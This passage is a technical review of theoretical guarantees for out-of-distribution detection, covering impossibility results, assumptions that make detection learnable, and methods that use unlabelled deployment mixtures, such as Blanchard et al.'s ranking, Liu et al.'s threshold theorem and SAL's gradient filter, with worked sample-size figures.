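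Fang and colleagues consider this case realistic because developers have only finitely many ID datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But a dataset is only a sample from a distribution, and the theorem requires the candidate distributions to be known in advance, along with a suitable function for each. When only one domain is allowed, the algorithm in their proof uses only the size of its sample, not the contents. The theorem is therefore of little use to a developer who cannot write down the candidate distributions.

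Another restriction bounds the density of the inputs. Relative to a chosen measure of volume whose total over all inputs is finite, an equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs must have a density between 1/b and b everywhere, for some fixed b. If H also contains a perfect function for every allowed domain (the realisable case) and has a finite Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to more than two classes, then detection is learnable at nearly the same rate of 1/√n.

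With a single training class, one can choose the function that accepts the smallest volume among those that accept the whole in-distribution sample.

- With enough data, its false-alarm rate is at most ε. The ID density is at least 2/b throughout the ID region, so the part of that region it wrongly flags has a volume of at most εb/2.
- It accepts no more volume in total than the perfect function, so it accepts a volume of at most εb/2 outside the ID region.
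- The outlier density there is at most 2b, so the miss rate is at most b²ε.

For b = 2, a false-alarm rate of 1% means a miss rate of at most 4%. For b = 10 the bound is 100%, which is no guarantee. The restriction is also hard to justify in practice, because it implies that outliers fill all the space that the ID data leave free and are nowhere tightly concentrated. A single new insect species whose specimens all look alike would violate it.

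### Sample sizes that depend on the distribution

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), Konstantin Garov and Kamalika Chaudhuri argue that these results are too pessimistic, partly because the definition requires one error sequence for all domains. They call detection uniformly learnable if some sample size N(ε, δ) is enough for every allowed domain. For non-uniform learnability, there must be an algorithm that draws ID inputs until a stopping rule applies, always stops eventually, and returns a detector whose risk is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The user can trust the detector once the algorithm stops, but the number of inputs needed may depend on the domain, so the user cannot know in advance how much data to collect.

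Garov and Chaudhuri ignore class labels and let the detector accept any set of inputs. They focus on the realisable case, so they restrict only the distributions. Their basic procedure finds every allowed domain whose ID support contains the sample, and accepts the points that lie outside all of those domains' OOD supports.

This procedure has a miss rate of 0%, whatever sample it receives. Its weakness is the false-alarm rate, which depends on where the assumptions allow outliers to occur. If the only assumption is that the supports are disjoint, an outlier could occur at any point that is not in the sample. The procedure then accepts only exact copies of its training inputs, so its false-alarm rate for continuous measurements is 100%.

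### The counterexample

A better algorithm cannot solve this problem. Garov and Chaudhuri prove this with a small set of domains on the real line. In the first domain, the ID inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and all outliers are at the point 3. In each of the others, the ID inputs are uniform on [0, 1] except for a gap of some width w. The ID inputs that would have fallen into the gap are at the point 3 instead, and all outliers are at a single point y in the gap.

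Suppose an algorithm has an expected total risk of at most λ in all of these domains. We run it on the first domain and choose n large enough that it almost always stops within n draws.

1. Pick any point y in [0, 1] and compare the first domain with one that has a very narrow gap around y. The two produce the same sample unless one of the draws falls into the gap, which has a probability of at most nw. As w shrinks, the algorithm becomes almost equally likely to accept y in both domains.
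2. In the domain with the gap, accepting y means missing every outlier, at a cost of π. The algorithm can therefore accept y with a probability of at most about λ/π.
3. This is true for every y in [0, 1]. In the first domain, where all of these points are ID, the algorithm therefore accepts on average at most a fraction λ/π of the inputs. Its expected total risk there is at least (1 − π)(1 − λ/π).
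4. That risk must not exceed λ, which gives λ ≥ π(1 − π).

For π = 0.1 the bound is 0.09, barely below the 0.10 that a detector achieves by accepting everything. The argument applies even if the algorithm knows π in advance, and it also rules out non-uniform learning.

Yet a very simple H contains a perfect detector for each of these domains. H consists of the functions that accept every point on the line except one. The perfect detector flags 3 in the first domain and y in the others. (Garov and Chaudhuri write the accepted set as the interval [0, 1] minus a point, which would flag the ID inputs at 3.) The VC dimension of H is 1, because a function can flag any one point but never two at once.

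This refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. As Garov and Chaudhuri quote it, the conjecture is that detection is learnable if H meets two conditions. H must be good enough for ordinary agnostic learning, which a finite VC dimension ensures, and for every allowed domain it must contain a function that is nearly the best on both ID inputs and outliers. Here H contains a perfect function, but detection is still not learnable.

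Detection remains unlearnable in this example even if H satisfies the compatibility condition, which requires a single function that handles every OOD distribution that can accompany a given ID distribution. A function that flags only one point cannot do this, because it misses other possible outliers in the gap. A slightly larger H, whose functions each flag one interval and accept everything else, satisfies the condition and has a VC dimension of only 2. The impossibility proof still applies because it does not depend on H. Compatibility was sufficient when there were finitely many ID distributions, but this example has one for every possible gap.

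A finite VC dimension is not enough to guarantee learning here. In ordinary classification, it ensures uniform convergence, so the learner can pick a good function by counting errors on the sample. With only ID data, the learner can count false alarms but not missed outliers. In the first domain, every function that flags a single point has a false-alarm rate of 0, and all but one of them miss every outlier, so the learner cannot tell from the sample which one is right.

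### A no-free-lunch theorem

Garov and Chaudhuri adapt the VC dimension to sets of domains. A set of domains shatters a group of points if, for every way of dividing the group in two, some domain in the set has one part in its ID support and the other in its OOD support. Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that detection is still not uniformly learnable if the set shatters arbitrarily large groups, meaning its VC dimension is infinite, and places no restriction on how probability is distributed within the supports.

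To prove this, take 3N shattered points and choose 2N of them at random. The ID inputs are spread evenly over these 2N points and the outliers over the other N. After N draws, at least N of the ID points have not appeared in the sample, and nothing distinguishes them from the outliers. Accepting all the unseen points misses every outlier, which gives a risk of π. Flagging them all rejects at least half of the ID inputs, which gives a risk of at least (1 − π)/2. Mixing the two strategies cannot reduce the risk below the smaller of these values, so the expected total risk is at least min(π, (1 − π)/2). For π = 0.5, this is 0.25.

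### Which assumptions are enough

Garov and Chaudhuri then add further assumptions and record what each combination allows.

| Assumptions | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance apart | Yes | If the ID support is bounded |
| Disjoint supports, Hölder-continuous ID or OOD density | Yes | If the ID support is bounded |
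| Disjoint supports, convex ID support | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| Disjoint supports, convex ID support, ID distribution with a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions, even if the ID support is bounded |

A bounded ID support means that no two ID inputs can be further apart than a known distance.

A density f is Hölder-continuous if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ for fixed constants C and γ, so it cannot change abruptly. If the OOD density is Hölder-continuous and the supports are disjoint, that density is 0 at every ID input and at most C·r^γ at a distance r from one. A detector that accepts small neighbourhoods of the training inputs will therefore miss few outliers, even if the two supports come arbitrarily close. If the ID density is Hölder-continuous instead, ID inputs are rare near outliers, and a detector can safely flag regions that contain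 few training inputs. Fang and colleagues had described detecting outliers that resemble the ID data as an open question. The Hölder results resolve the question for disjoint supports, provided the developer knows C and γ.

Convexity means that any point between two possible ID inputs is also a possible ID input. The procedure can then accept the convex hull of the sample, the smallest convex region that contains it. This works very well when each input is a single measurement. The detector then accepts everything between the smallest and largest training values, and (2/ε) ln(2/δ) training inputs are enough, or 148 for ε = δ = 0.05.

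In two dimensions the approach can fail completely. If nearly all ID inputs lie on the rim of a disc, the convex hull of any finite sample touches the rim only at the sample points, and the detector flags nearly all other ID inputs. If the ID distribution must have a density, no probability can lie exactly on the rim, and the false-alarm rate falls to 0 as the sample grows. But the inputs can still be concentrated so close to the rim that no fixed sample size is enough for every such distribution.

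Convexity is also a doubtful assumption for a classifier with several classes. The measurements of two known insect species may form separate clusters, and an unknown species with measurements between those clusters would lie inside the convex hull.

### Counting cells

The most intuitive assumption is that every outlier is more than some distance τ from every possible ID input. A detector that accepts only the inputs within τ of a training input then never misses an outlier. Only its false-alarm rate depends on the sample, and a covering argument bounds that rate.

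Suppose that inputs consist of p measurements and that no two ID inputs are further apart than R. All ID inputs then fit into a cube with sides of length 2R, centred on any one of them. Divide the cube into k small cells with sides of at most τ/√p, which makes the diagonal of each cell at most τ. Once a cell contains a training input, the detector accepts the whole cell. It takes about 2R√p/τ cells to span each side of the cube, so

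k ≈ (2R√p / τ)^p

Call a cell heavy if an ID input falls into it with probability at least ε/k. The other cells together contain less than ε of the ID probability, so the false-alarm rate is at most ε once every heavy cell contains a training input. A given heavy cell is still empty after n draws with probability at most (1 − ε/k)^n, which is at most e^(−εn/k). By the union bound, the probability that any heavy cell is empty is at most k·e^(−εn/k). Setting this equal to δ gives

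n = (k/ε) · ln(k/δ)

(Garov and Chaudhuri print ln(k/ε), but the union bound gives ln(k/δ).) The sample size is roughly proportional to the number of cells, and that number grows at least exponentially with the number of measurements. With τ equal to half of R, and ε = δ = 0.05:

| Measurements p | Cells k | ID inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 350 |
| 2 | 36 | 4,700 |
| 3 | 343 | 61,000 |
| 10 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 8 × 10¹³ |

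A better proof could reduce these numbers but not remove the exponential growth. For example, if τ is a quarter of R, at least 2^p points fit into the ID region with every pair more than τ apart. The allowed domains shatter these points, so by the no-free-lunch argument, no algorithm with fewer than about 2^p/3 training inputs can guarantee a low risk in every domain. At p = 50, that is more than 10¹⁴ inputs.

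The union bound improves if the ID data occupy only a small part of the cube, because it has to cover only the cells that ID inputs can reach. There are far fewer of these cells if the inputs lie close to a low-dimensional surface. This is one reason to measure distances between the internal features of a trained network instead of raw pixels. However, the separation then has to hold for the features, and it fails if the network maps an unfamiliar object to the same features as a familiar one. Developers cannot detect this from the ID sample, nor can they use the sample to check whether their value of τ is too large. If it is, a zero miss rate is no longer guaranteed.

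Without a bound on R, uniform learning is impossible. The points 2τ, 4τ, 6τ and so on can be divided between ID and OOD in any way, so the allowed domains shatter sets of any size. Non-uniform learning is still possible. The algorithm first draws (2/ε) ln(2/δ) inputs, 148 in the running example, and measures the largest distance from a fixed starting input to any of them. With high probability, a ball of that radius around the starting input contains all but ε/2 of the ID probability. The algorithm then counts the cells in this ball to work out how many more inputs it needs.

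### The objection from benchmarks

Detectors trained without outliers often do well on benchmarks despite the many impossibility results. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and benchmarks may have favourable properties, such as a clear distance between ID and OOD inputs. They also point out that the theory considers the worst case. Under an impossibility theorem, every algorithm fails in some allowed domain. Nobody chooses benchmark datasets to defeat a particular algorithm, so an algorithm can do well on all of them without contradicting the theorem.

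Separation between ID data and outliers plausibly matters. Fang and colleagues note that in many common benchmarks the two differ in content and style, as with handwritten digits and photographs. They prove that if the supports are more than τ apart and the input space is closed and bounded, detection is learnable and a nearest-neighbour detector converges to the best achievable risk. They expect more trouble with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, because such similar datasets may overlap.

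But the reply is a hypothesis, and neither group tests it by measuring the distance between the supports in a benchmark. Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their results do not yet explain why detectors succeed on such varied data. Even if the hypothesis is correct, it explains results on the benchmark's outliers without showing that they extend to other outliers. ODIN's AUROC varies widely from one outlier dataset to another, which suggests that favourable conditions are far from universal.

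Garov and Chaudhuri suggest replacing the worst case with an average over domains, which would require a developer to say how likely each domain is. They also suggest giving the detector a batch of unlabelled inputs from deployment, which would provide some information about the outliers that occur there.

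## Guarantees from an unlabelled mixture: setting the alarm threshold

Unlabelled inputs from deployment contain the outliers that the detector will face, mixed with ID inputs. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, showed that a developer can use such a mixture in place of labelled outliers to learn which inputs are most suspicious. Liu and colleagues later used such a mixture to set the alarm threshold, with a guarantee on the miss rate. Both results hold for any outlier distribution, without the separation or smoothness assumptions that learning from ID data alone requires, but they need very large samples when outliers are rare.

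### The best ranking does not depend on the outlier share

Blanchard and colleagues start from the Neyman-Pearson problem of minimising the miss rate under a false-alarm cap. If the developer knew both distributions, a classical result, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, would give the answer: flag the inputs with the highest density ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x), and lower the cut-off until the false-alarm rate reaches the cap. Without a sample of outliers, the developer cannot estimate this ratio directly. But the density of the mixture is (1 − π)p_in + πp_out, and dividing by p_in gives

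p_mix(x)/p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π · p_out(x)/p_in(x)

As long as π is above zero, the left side rises whenever the OOD ratio on the right rises. Both ratios therefore rank inputs in the same order, so the best test of mixture against ID is also the best test of OOD against ID at every false-alarm rate. The developer can train an ordinary classifier to tell the ID sample from the mixture and use its output as the score, without knowing π. Scott and Blanchard (2009) had presented the idea at a conference the year before, in *Novelty detection*.

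Suppose specimens of one shape are eight times as common among the foreign insects as among the known ones, and specimens of another shape are half as common. At π = 0.1 the mixture ratios are 1.7 and 0.95, and at π = 0.01 they are 1.07 and 0.995. The order is the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.75 to 0.075, so it takes much more data to tell which ratio is larger.

Detectors trained on ID data alone commonly flag inputs where p_in is low. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this is optimal only if outliers are spread evenly over the region where ID inputs occur. Such a detector will accept a foreign species that looks just like the most typical specimens of a known one. In the mixture, the foreign species shows up as a surplus of specimens with that appearance.

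### Where 1/π enters the error bound

A classifier trained on finite samples only approximates the best test. Let f be its false-alarm rate, M its miss rate and b the fraction of the mixture that it accepts. Let M* and b* be the values for the best detector in the set H under a false-alarm cap c. Blanchard and colleagues assume that this best detector uses its whole allowance of false alarms, which is possible if detectors may flag some inputs at random. The mixture identity gives b = (1 − π)(1 − f) + πM for the trained detector and b* = (1 − π)(1 − c) + πM* for the best one. Subtracting and solving for the excess miss rate gives

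M − M* = [ (b − b*) + (1 − π)(f − c) ] / π

If the trained detector accepts 0.5 percentage points more of the mixture than the best detector and exceeds the cap by 0.2 points, its excess miss rate is 6.8 points at π = 0.1 and 70 points at π = 0.01.

Blanchard and colleagues turn this into a finite-sample bound for sets H with VC dimension d. Their learner chooses the detector that accepts the least of the mixture, among those whose false-alarm rate on the ID sample is below the cap plus a small slack. Write e(k) for √((d ln k + ln(1/δ))/k), which is roughly the sampling error with k inputs. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

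- the false-alarm rate exceeds the cap by at most e(n);
- the miss rate exceeds the best achievable one by at most (e(n) + e(m))/π.

(The paper's false-alarm bound uses the size of the mixture where it should use the size of the ID sample.) Ignoring logarithms, limiting the excess miss rate to ε requires on the order of d/(π²ε²) inputs in each sample. The constant is unspecified, so the bound doesn't give an actual sample size, but reducing π from 10% to 1% multiplies the requirement by 100.

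The error bound is smaller for the fraction of alarms that are genuine. Here the error is divided by the fraction of the mixture that the best detector flags, which is at least (1 − π)c because that detector's false-alarm rate equals the cap c. With c = 5% and π = 1%, the multiplier is at most about 20 instead of 100. But the fraction of alarms that are genuine is itself small when outliers are rare, so an error of a few percentage points matters much more.

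For identified outliers, the inverse-square-root rate in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* applies if H contains two detectors that each flag an input the other accepts, and that both accept some third input. Every H with a VC dimension of at least 3 contains such a pair, but a set of detectors that share a score function and differ only in their threshold does not. The best detector in such a set under a false-alarm cap is the one whose threshold just reaches the cap, and the ID distribution alone determines that threshold. So a developer who caps the false-alarm rate needs the mixture to choose a score function, but not to choose a threshold.

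### When the mixture contains few outliers or none

If π = 0, both samples come from the same distribution and the classifier can do no better than chance. Blanchard and colleagues suggest a hybrid method that adds artificial points, spread evenly over the input region, to the mixture. If there are no real outliers, the classifier learns to separate ID data from the artificial points, which amounts to flagging regions of low ID density. If there are many real outliers, they outweigh the artificial ones. The developer has to compromise on the fraction p of artificial points, because the bound divides the errors by p when π is zero, which favours a large p, but the artificial points can add about p/π to the excess miss rate when π is positive.

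They compared the methods on 18 standard two-class datasets, using one class as ID data and the other as outliers. The ID-only method estimated the ID density, and the mixture method estimated the ratio of the two densities. There were also three hybrids with different amounts of artificial data. For each dataset they ranked the five methods by AUROC, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The average ranks were:

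| Outlier share π | ID data only | Mixture | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.28 | 1.94 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 3.28 | 3.83 | 2.56 |
| 10% | 2.83 | 4.00 | 2.28 |
| 0% | 1.89 | 4.39 | 2.72 |

The mixture method is clearly better than the ID-only method when half of the mixture is OOD, and worse at 20% and below. On a dataset with 60 measurements per input, however, the mixture method was better even at π = 10%. Its AUROC was 0.935 at π = 50% and 0.630 at π = 10%, while the ID-only method's was 0.415, which is worse than guessing. On a heart-disease dataset, the ID-only method had an AUROC of 0.793, while the mixture method's fell from 0.854 to 0.593 as π went from 50% to 10%.

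Sample size probably explains much of this decline. In the smallest datasets, the mixture contained fewer than ten outliers at π = 10%. The mixture ratio gives the best possible ranking when the developer knows it exactly, but with so few outliers, an estimate of it can be worse than a crude rule based on ID data. The mixture helped most on datasets with many measurements, where the assumption of evenly spread outliers seems least accurate.

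### Setting the threshold by subtraction

Liu and colleagues instead require the detector to catch, say, 95% of the foreign insects, with as few false alarms as that allows. To find the threshold, they apply the mixture identity at every possible value of τ.

Let a(τ), b(τ) and M(τ) be the fractions of ID inputs, of the mixture and of outliers that score at least τ, so that the detector accepts them. Plotted against τ, M(τ) describes the whole distribution of outlier scores, although nobody has identified a single outlier. The algorithm has four steps:

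1. Score every input in both samples.
2. For each score that occurs, treat it as a threshold τ and compute the fractions â(τ) and b̂(τ) of the two samples that the detector would accept.
3. Estimate the miss rate as M̂(τ) = (b̂(τ) − (1 − π)â(τ))/π.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which M̂(τ) is at most q, the miss rate to aim for.

The lowest such threshold causes the fewest false alarms. For example, let π = 0.1 and q = 0.05. At one threshold the detector accepts 99% of the ID sample and 89.6% of the mixture, so M̂ is (0.896 − 0.891)/0.1 = 0.05. At a slightly lower threshold it accepts 99.5% and 90.55%, so M̂ is 0.10, which is above q. The algorithm therefore chooses the higher threshold, which flags 1% of known insects.

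M̂ can turn negative, and it can also rise where the true miss rate must fall, because it is a difference between two noisy curves. Liu and colleagues tried to correct both problems by fitting the closest curve that moves in only one direction and then limiting it to values between 0 and 1. In simulations with π = 0.1 and 1,000 inputs per sample, this raised the average detection rate from 93.4% to 96.9%, but also the average false-alarm rate from 1.7% to 31.3%. They concluded that the correction did not improve the algorithm.

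### The theorem and its proof

Suppose both samples contain n independent draws. Liu and colleagues prove that if

n > ½ · ln( 2 / (1 − √(1 − δ)) ) · (1/ε²) · ((2 − π)/π)²

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a threshold with a true miss rate of at most q + ε. They assume that scores have continuous distributions. The proof follows the error through the subtraction.

1. At any threshold, the error in M̂ is at most the error in b̂ plus (1 − π) times the error in â, all divided by π.
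2. If both of these errors are at most t, the error in M̂ is at most (2 − π)t/π. It is therefore at most ε if t = πε/(2 − π).
3. By Massart's inequality (the sharp version of the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality), the probability that a sample's estimated curve is off by more than t at any threshold is at most 2 exp(−2nt²).
4. The sample size in the theorem makes this probability smaller than 1 − √(1 − δ). The two samples are independent, so both curves are accurate with probability at least √(1 − δ) · √(1 − δ) = 1 − δ.
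5. In that case the true miss rate at the chosen threshold is at most M̂ + ε, and the algorithm chose the threshold so that M̂ is at most q.

For ε = δ = 0.05, the theorem requires the following sample sizes:

| Outlier share π | Inputs in each sample | Outliers in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7,900 | 3,900 |
| 20% | 71,000 | 14,000 |
| 10% | 315,000 | 32,000 |
| 5% | 1.3 million | 66,000 |
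| 1% | 35 million | 350,000 |

The required number of outliers also increases as outliers become rarer, because the mixture contains more ID inputs to subtract for each outlier. With membership labels, 738 outliers would be enough for the same ε and δ. At π = 10%, a scientist would find about that many by sorting 7,400 specimens, which may well be easier than collecting 315,000 unsorted ones.

These figures use q = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, which guarantees a miss rate of at most 10%. To guarantee 5%, q + ε must be at most 0.05. Setting both to 0.025 quadruples the required sample size, to about 1.3 million at π = 10%. A larger ε would need less data but require a smaller q, and therefore a stricter threshold and more false alarms.

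Clean ID data are often easier to collect than a mixture, but they only help up to a point. Even with unlimited ID data, which removes the error in â, the mixture must still contain ln(2/δ)/(2ε²π²) inputs, or about 74,000 at π = 10%. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022) gives the best way to divide a fixed total between the two samples. If both may fail with equal probability, the mixture should be (1 − π)^(−2/3) times as large as the ID sample. An even split is therefore almost ideal when outliers are rare, but at π = 90% more than four fifths of the inputs should go to the mixture.

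Raising π is a more effective way to reduce the amount of data needed. Liu and colleagues suggest enriching the mixture with outliers where possible, for instance by sampling at sites where foreign species are common. Increasing π from 1% to 10% reduces the data requirement by a factor of 110. The chosen threshold remains valid when the outlier share in deployment is different, as long as the outliers come from the same distribution. The algorithm needs a value for π, but an upper bound is enough if the developer can tolerate more false alarms.

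### Any score function will do, but a poor one causes false alarms

The proof of the miss-rate guarantee does not depend on how well the scores separate outliers from ID inputs, so the guarantee would hold even for random scores. Random scores have the same distribution for outliers and ID inputs, so a threshold that catches 95% of outliers also flags 95% of ID inputs, which makes the detector useless.

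The false-alarm rate therefore depends on the score function, and the theorem does not limit it, but the developer can measure it. The 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues adds a bound that holds jointly with the miss-rate guarantee. Under this bound, the true false-alarm rate exceeds the rate on the ID sample by at most √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)). At π = 10%, with ε and δ still at 0.05, the combined guarantee needs about 366,000 inputs in each sample, which makes the margin on the false-alarm rate a quarter of a percentage point. If the measured rate is too high, the developer has to find a better score function or accept more misses.

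The theorem also assumes that the score function is fixed before the two samples are drawn. Liu and colleagues estimated â on the detector's training inputs, so the proof does not cover their experiments, even though they scored each input only with trees that had not been trained on it. A developer who wants the exact guarantee should set aside fresh ID data for setting the threshold.

### How much data was enough in simulations

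To find out how conservative the theorem is, Liu and colleagues generated inputs with nine measurements each. For ID inputs, every measurement was normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For outliers, three or four randomly chosen measurements had mean 3 instead, so the outliers did not form a single cluster. The score came from an isolation forest, a set of randomly grown decision trees that easily separate unusual inputs from the rest. The researchers set q to 0.05, ran each combination of sample size and outlier share 100 times, and tested the thresholds on 20,000 fresh inputs of each kind.

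For each combination, they then found the miss rate that 95 of the 100 runs did not exceed, and calculated how many inputs the theorem would require to guarantee it. With 10,000 inputs per sample and π = 10%, for example, the miss rate was at most 8% in 95 runs, which corresponds to ε = 0.03. The theorem requires 862,000 inputs to guarantee that rate.

| Outlier share π | Required for the result reached with 1,000 inputs | Required for the result reached with 10,000 inputs | Excess factor at 10,000 |
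|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,460,000 | 9,310,000 | 931 |
| 5% | 308,000 | 1,550,000 | 155 |
| 10% | 157,000 | 862,000 | 86 |
| 20% | 177,000 | 776,000 | 78 |
| 50% | 112,000 | 379,000 | 38 |

Much of the excess comes from step 3 of the proof. Massart's inequality has to cover all thresholds, including those at which a detector accepts half of its inputs, where sampling noise is greatest. At the thresholds that matter here, the detector accepts nearly all ID inputs. If it accepts 98.6% of them, the standard deviation of â is less than a quarter of its worst-case value. The simulated mixtures also seem to have contained exactly the stated share of outliers, whereas the number of outliers in a real sample is random and the theorem has to allow for that variation. The true excess is therefore probably smaller than the excess in the table.

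The simulations also confirm that small samples are a problem. At π = 1%, a mixture of 100 inputs contains about one outlier, and the average detection rate was only 71%. Even with 10,000 inputs it was 92%, short of the 95% target. At π = 10% and 10,000 inputs, the average detection rate was 95.1% and the average false-alarm rate was 2.7%, compared with 1.4% for the ideal threshold. At π = 50% the algorithm matched the ideal threshold almost exactly. A second detector, LODA, which scores inputs on random one-dimensional projections, gave similar results.

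### Results on benchmark datasets

Liu and colleagues also tested the algorithm on six datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning data. They used some classes of each dataset as ID data and the rest as outliers. They set the threshold using nine tenths of the mixture, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this for each tenth. With q = 0.05, the false-alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, depending on the dataset and π.

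Detection rates were close to 95% on the three largest datasets and lower on some of the others. For instance, with LODA as the detector and 788 inputs per sample, the detection rate on a dataset of printed letters was 88.5% at π = 10% and 94.6% at π = 40%. These results do not show that the guarantee itself is useful at such sample sizes. At π = 10%, the largest UCI sample (13,624 inputs) gives ε = 0.24, so the theorem only guarantees a miss rate below 29%. The smallest (568 inputs) gives ε greater than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the miss rate.

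The detectors did much worse on images. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues used the digits 1, 3 and 7 as ID data and applied the isolation forest to the raw pixels. For Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, they trained a neural network on 200 classes, used its highest class probability as the score, and took 800 other classes as outliers. Averaged over repeated runs with the correct π and a target of 95%, the results were:

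| Dataset | Outlier share π | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 97.1% | 40.4% |
| MNIST | 40% | 95.7% | 33.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10% | 90.2% | 62.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40% | 94.8% | 66.9% |

On Tiny ImageNet at π = 10%, the detector would flag about 6,500 of every 10,000 inputs, and only one in seven of those would be an outlier. That is only slightly better than picking inputs at random, since one in ten is an outlier. More data would bring the detection rate closer to 95% but would not reduce the false alarms, because the scores of outliers and normal inputs overlap.

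When Liu and colleagues repeated the UCI experiments for the 2022 paper with different sample sizes, the false-alarm rates ranged from 0.06% to 85.05%. The isolation forest did very badly on Covertype, a dataset of forest types, even with the correct π. A classifier trained to tell the ID sample from the mixture gave better scores on the same data. This is Blanchard and colleagues' approach, and it combines naturally with the threshold algorithm because the developer can use the mixture first to learn the score function and then to set the threshold. For the theorem to apply, however, the developer has to set the threshold on a part of the mixture that was kept out of training, which leaves even fewer outliers for each step.

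## Guarantees from an unlabelled mixture: filtering outliers and training a detector

A classifier trained to tell the ID sample from the mixture treats every input in the mixture as an outlier. At π = 10%, 90% of these supposed outliers are ID inputs. These ID inputs do not change the best ranking, but they make it harder to learn from a limited sample. An alternative is to pick out the likely outliers first and train a detector on those. SAL ("Separate And Learn"; Du and colleagues, 2024) does this, with a bound on the trained detector's risk. SAL did very well on benchmarks, but its bound explains little of that success.

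### WOODS: training on the whole mixture

In *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2022) had already trained deep networks on unlabelled mixtures with a method called WOODS. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on photographs of plant diseases, describes WOODS as a constrained optimisation problem. The method trains a classifier and a detector together so that the detector accepts as little of the mixture as possible, subject to limits on the false-alarm rate and the classification error.

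Apart from the limit on classification error, this is the rule that Blanchard and colleagues analysed in 2010. But their finite-sample bound assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum over a set of classifiers with a modest VC dimension. A deep network trained on smooth substitutes for the error count may not find that minimum, and its VC dimension is too large for the bound to be useful.

### How SAL finds candidate outliers

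SAL looks for outliers in the gradients of an ordinary classifier. The gradient of the loss on an input lists how fast the loss would change if one adjusted each of the classifier's parameters. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a classifier on the n labelled ID inputs.
2. Compute the gradient for each of these inputs, using its class label, and take the average. This is the reference gradient.
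3. Compute the gradient for each of the m inputs in the mixture, using the label that the classifier predicts, and subtract the reference gradient.
4. Find the direction v along which these m differences have the largest total squared length. In linear algebra, v is the top singular vector of the matrix that contains the differences.
5. Score each input in the mixture by the squared length of its difference along v. Keep the inputs that score above a threshold T as candidate outliers. The developer can choose T so that, say, 95% of the ID sample scores below it.
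6. Train a detector to separate the ID sample from the candidates.

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, an input has a small gradient if the classifier is sure of its prediction. Suppose the classifier assigns one insect to a species with probability 0.97, while its highest probability for another insect is 0.41. If the network computes features of similar size for both, the second insect's gradient in the last layer is roughly 20 times as long. Because the score is a square, it can be about 400 times as high.

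If most outliers confuse the classifier, their gradients are large and dominate the total in step 4, so v points towards them even when outliers are a minority. An outlier that the classifier confidently mistakes for a known species has a small gradient, and the filter will probably miss it.

When Du and colleagues replaced the predicted labels in step 3 with random labels, the average FPR95 with CIFAR-100 as ID data rose from 1.88% to 57.39%. A wrong label gives even an ID input a large gradient, so the gradients no longer separate ID inputs from outliers.

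### Two bounds on the filter's errors

The filter can make two kinds of error. Let e_in be the fraction of the mixture's ID inputs that it keeps as candidate outliers, and e_out the fraction of the mixture's outliers that it overlooks. Du and colleagues prove that with probability at least 0.9, and up to constant factors in the terms with n and m,

e_in ≤ 8βR\*/T + (1/T)·√(D/n) + (1/T)·√( D / ((1 − π)m) )

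e_out ≤ δ(T) + √( D/(π²n) ) + √( max(D, A²/π²) / (π²(1 − π)m) )

R\* is the optimal ID risk, the lowest expected loss that any classifier in the set can achieve on labelled ID inputs. D is the number of parameters of the classifier, and β limits how quickly the gradient can change as the parameters change. The main error δ(T), which is unrelated to the failure probability δ, is

δ(T) = max(0, 1 − A/π) / (1 − T/M′), where A = 0.98η²ζ² − 8βR\*

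M′ is an upper bound on the scores. The discrepancy ζ is a lower bound on the distance between the average gradient of ID inputs and that of the mixture, and it must hold for every classifier with a low ID risk. The number η lies between 0 and 1 and must be small enough that (1 − η)²ζ² exceeds the ID risk term 8βR\*. If R\* is zero, η can be arbitrarily close to 1.

The terms in n and m are sampling errors. A larger ID sample gives a better classifier and a more accurate reference gradient, and a larger mixture gives a more accurate direction v. For e_out these errors are divided by π, as in the mixture identity. The factor 1 − π appears because the proof also needs enough ID inputs in the mixture.

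The bound on e_in relies on the fact that, for smooth, non-negative losses, the squared length of the gradient is at most 2β times the loss. ID inputs with a low loss therefore have small gradients. This still holds when the gradient is computed with the predicted label, because the loss for that label is never higher than the loss for the true one. The average score of the mixture's ID inputs is then at most 8βR\* plus sampling error. By Markov's inequality, the fraction of them that score above T is at most this bound divided by T.

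For e_out, the proof needs to show that outliers have high scores:

1. No direction gives the mixture a higher average score than v. That average is therefore at least the squared distance between the mixture's mean gradient and the reference gradient, which is close to ζ² if the ID loss is small.
2. ID inputs contribute at most 8βR\*, so at least A must come from the outliers. Since they make up a fraction π of the mixture, their own average score is at least A/π.
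3. Scores cannot exceed M′. If the outliers' average is close to this limit, only a few of them can score below T.

### Rare outliers make the condition harder to meet

Du and colleagues show that the main error δ(T) is zero if

ζ ≥ 2.011·√(8βR\*) + 1.011·√π

Even with an ID risk of zero, ζ has to be about √π. This threshold falls as outliers become rarer, from 0.32 at π = 10% to 0.1 at π = 1%, but that doesn't necessarily make the condition easier to satisfy, because ζ compares ID inputs with a mixture that is itself mostly ID. The mixture's mean gradient is (1 − π) times the ID mean plus π times the outlier mean, so if the ID and outlier means are a distance g apart, the ID and mixture means are πg apart.

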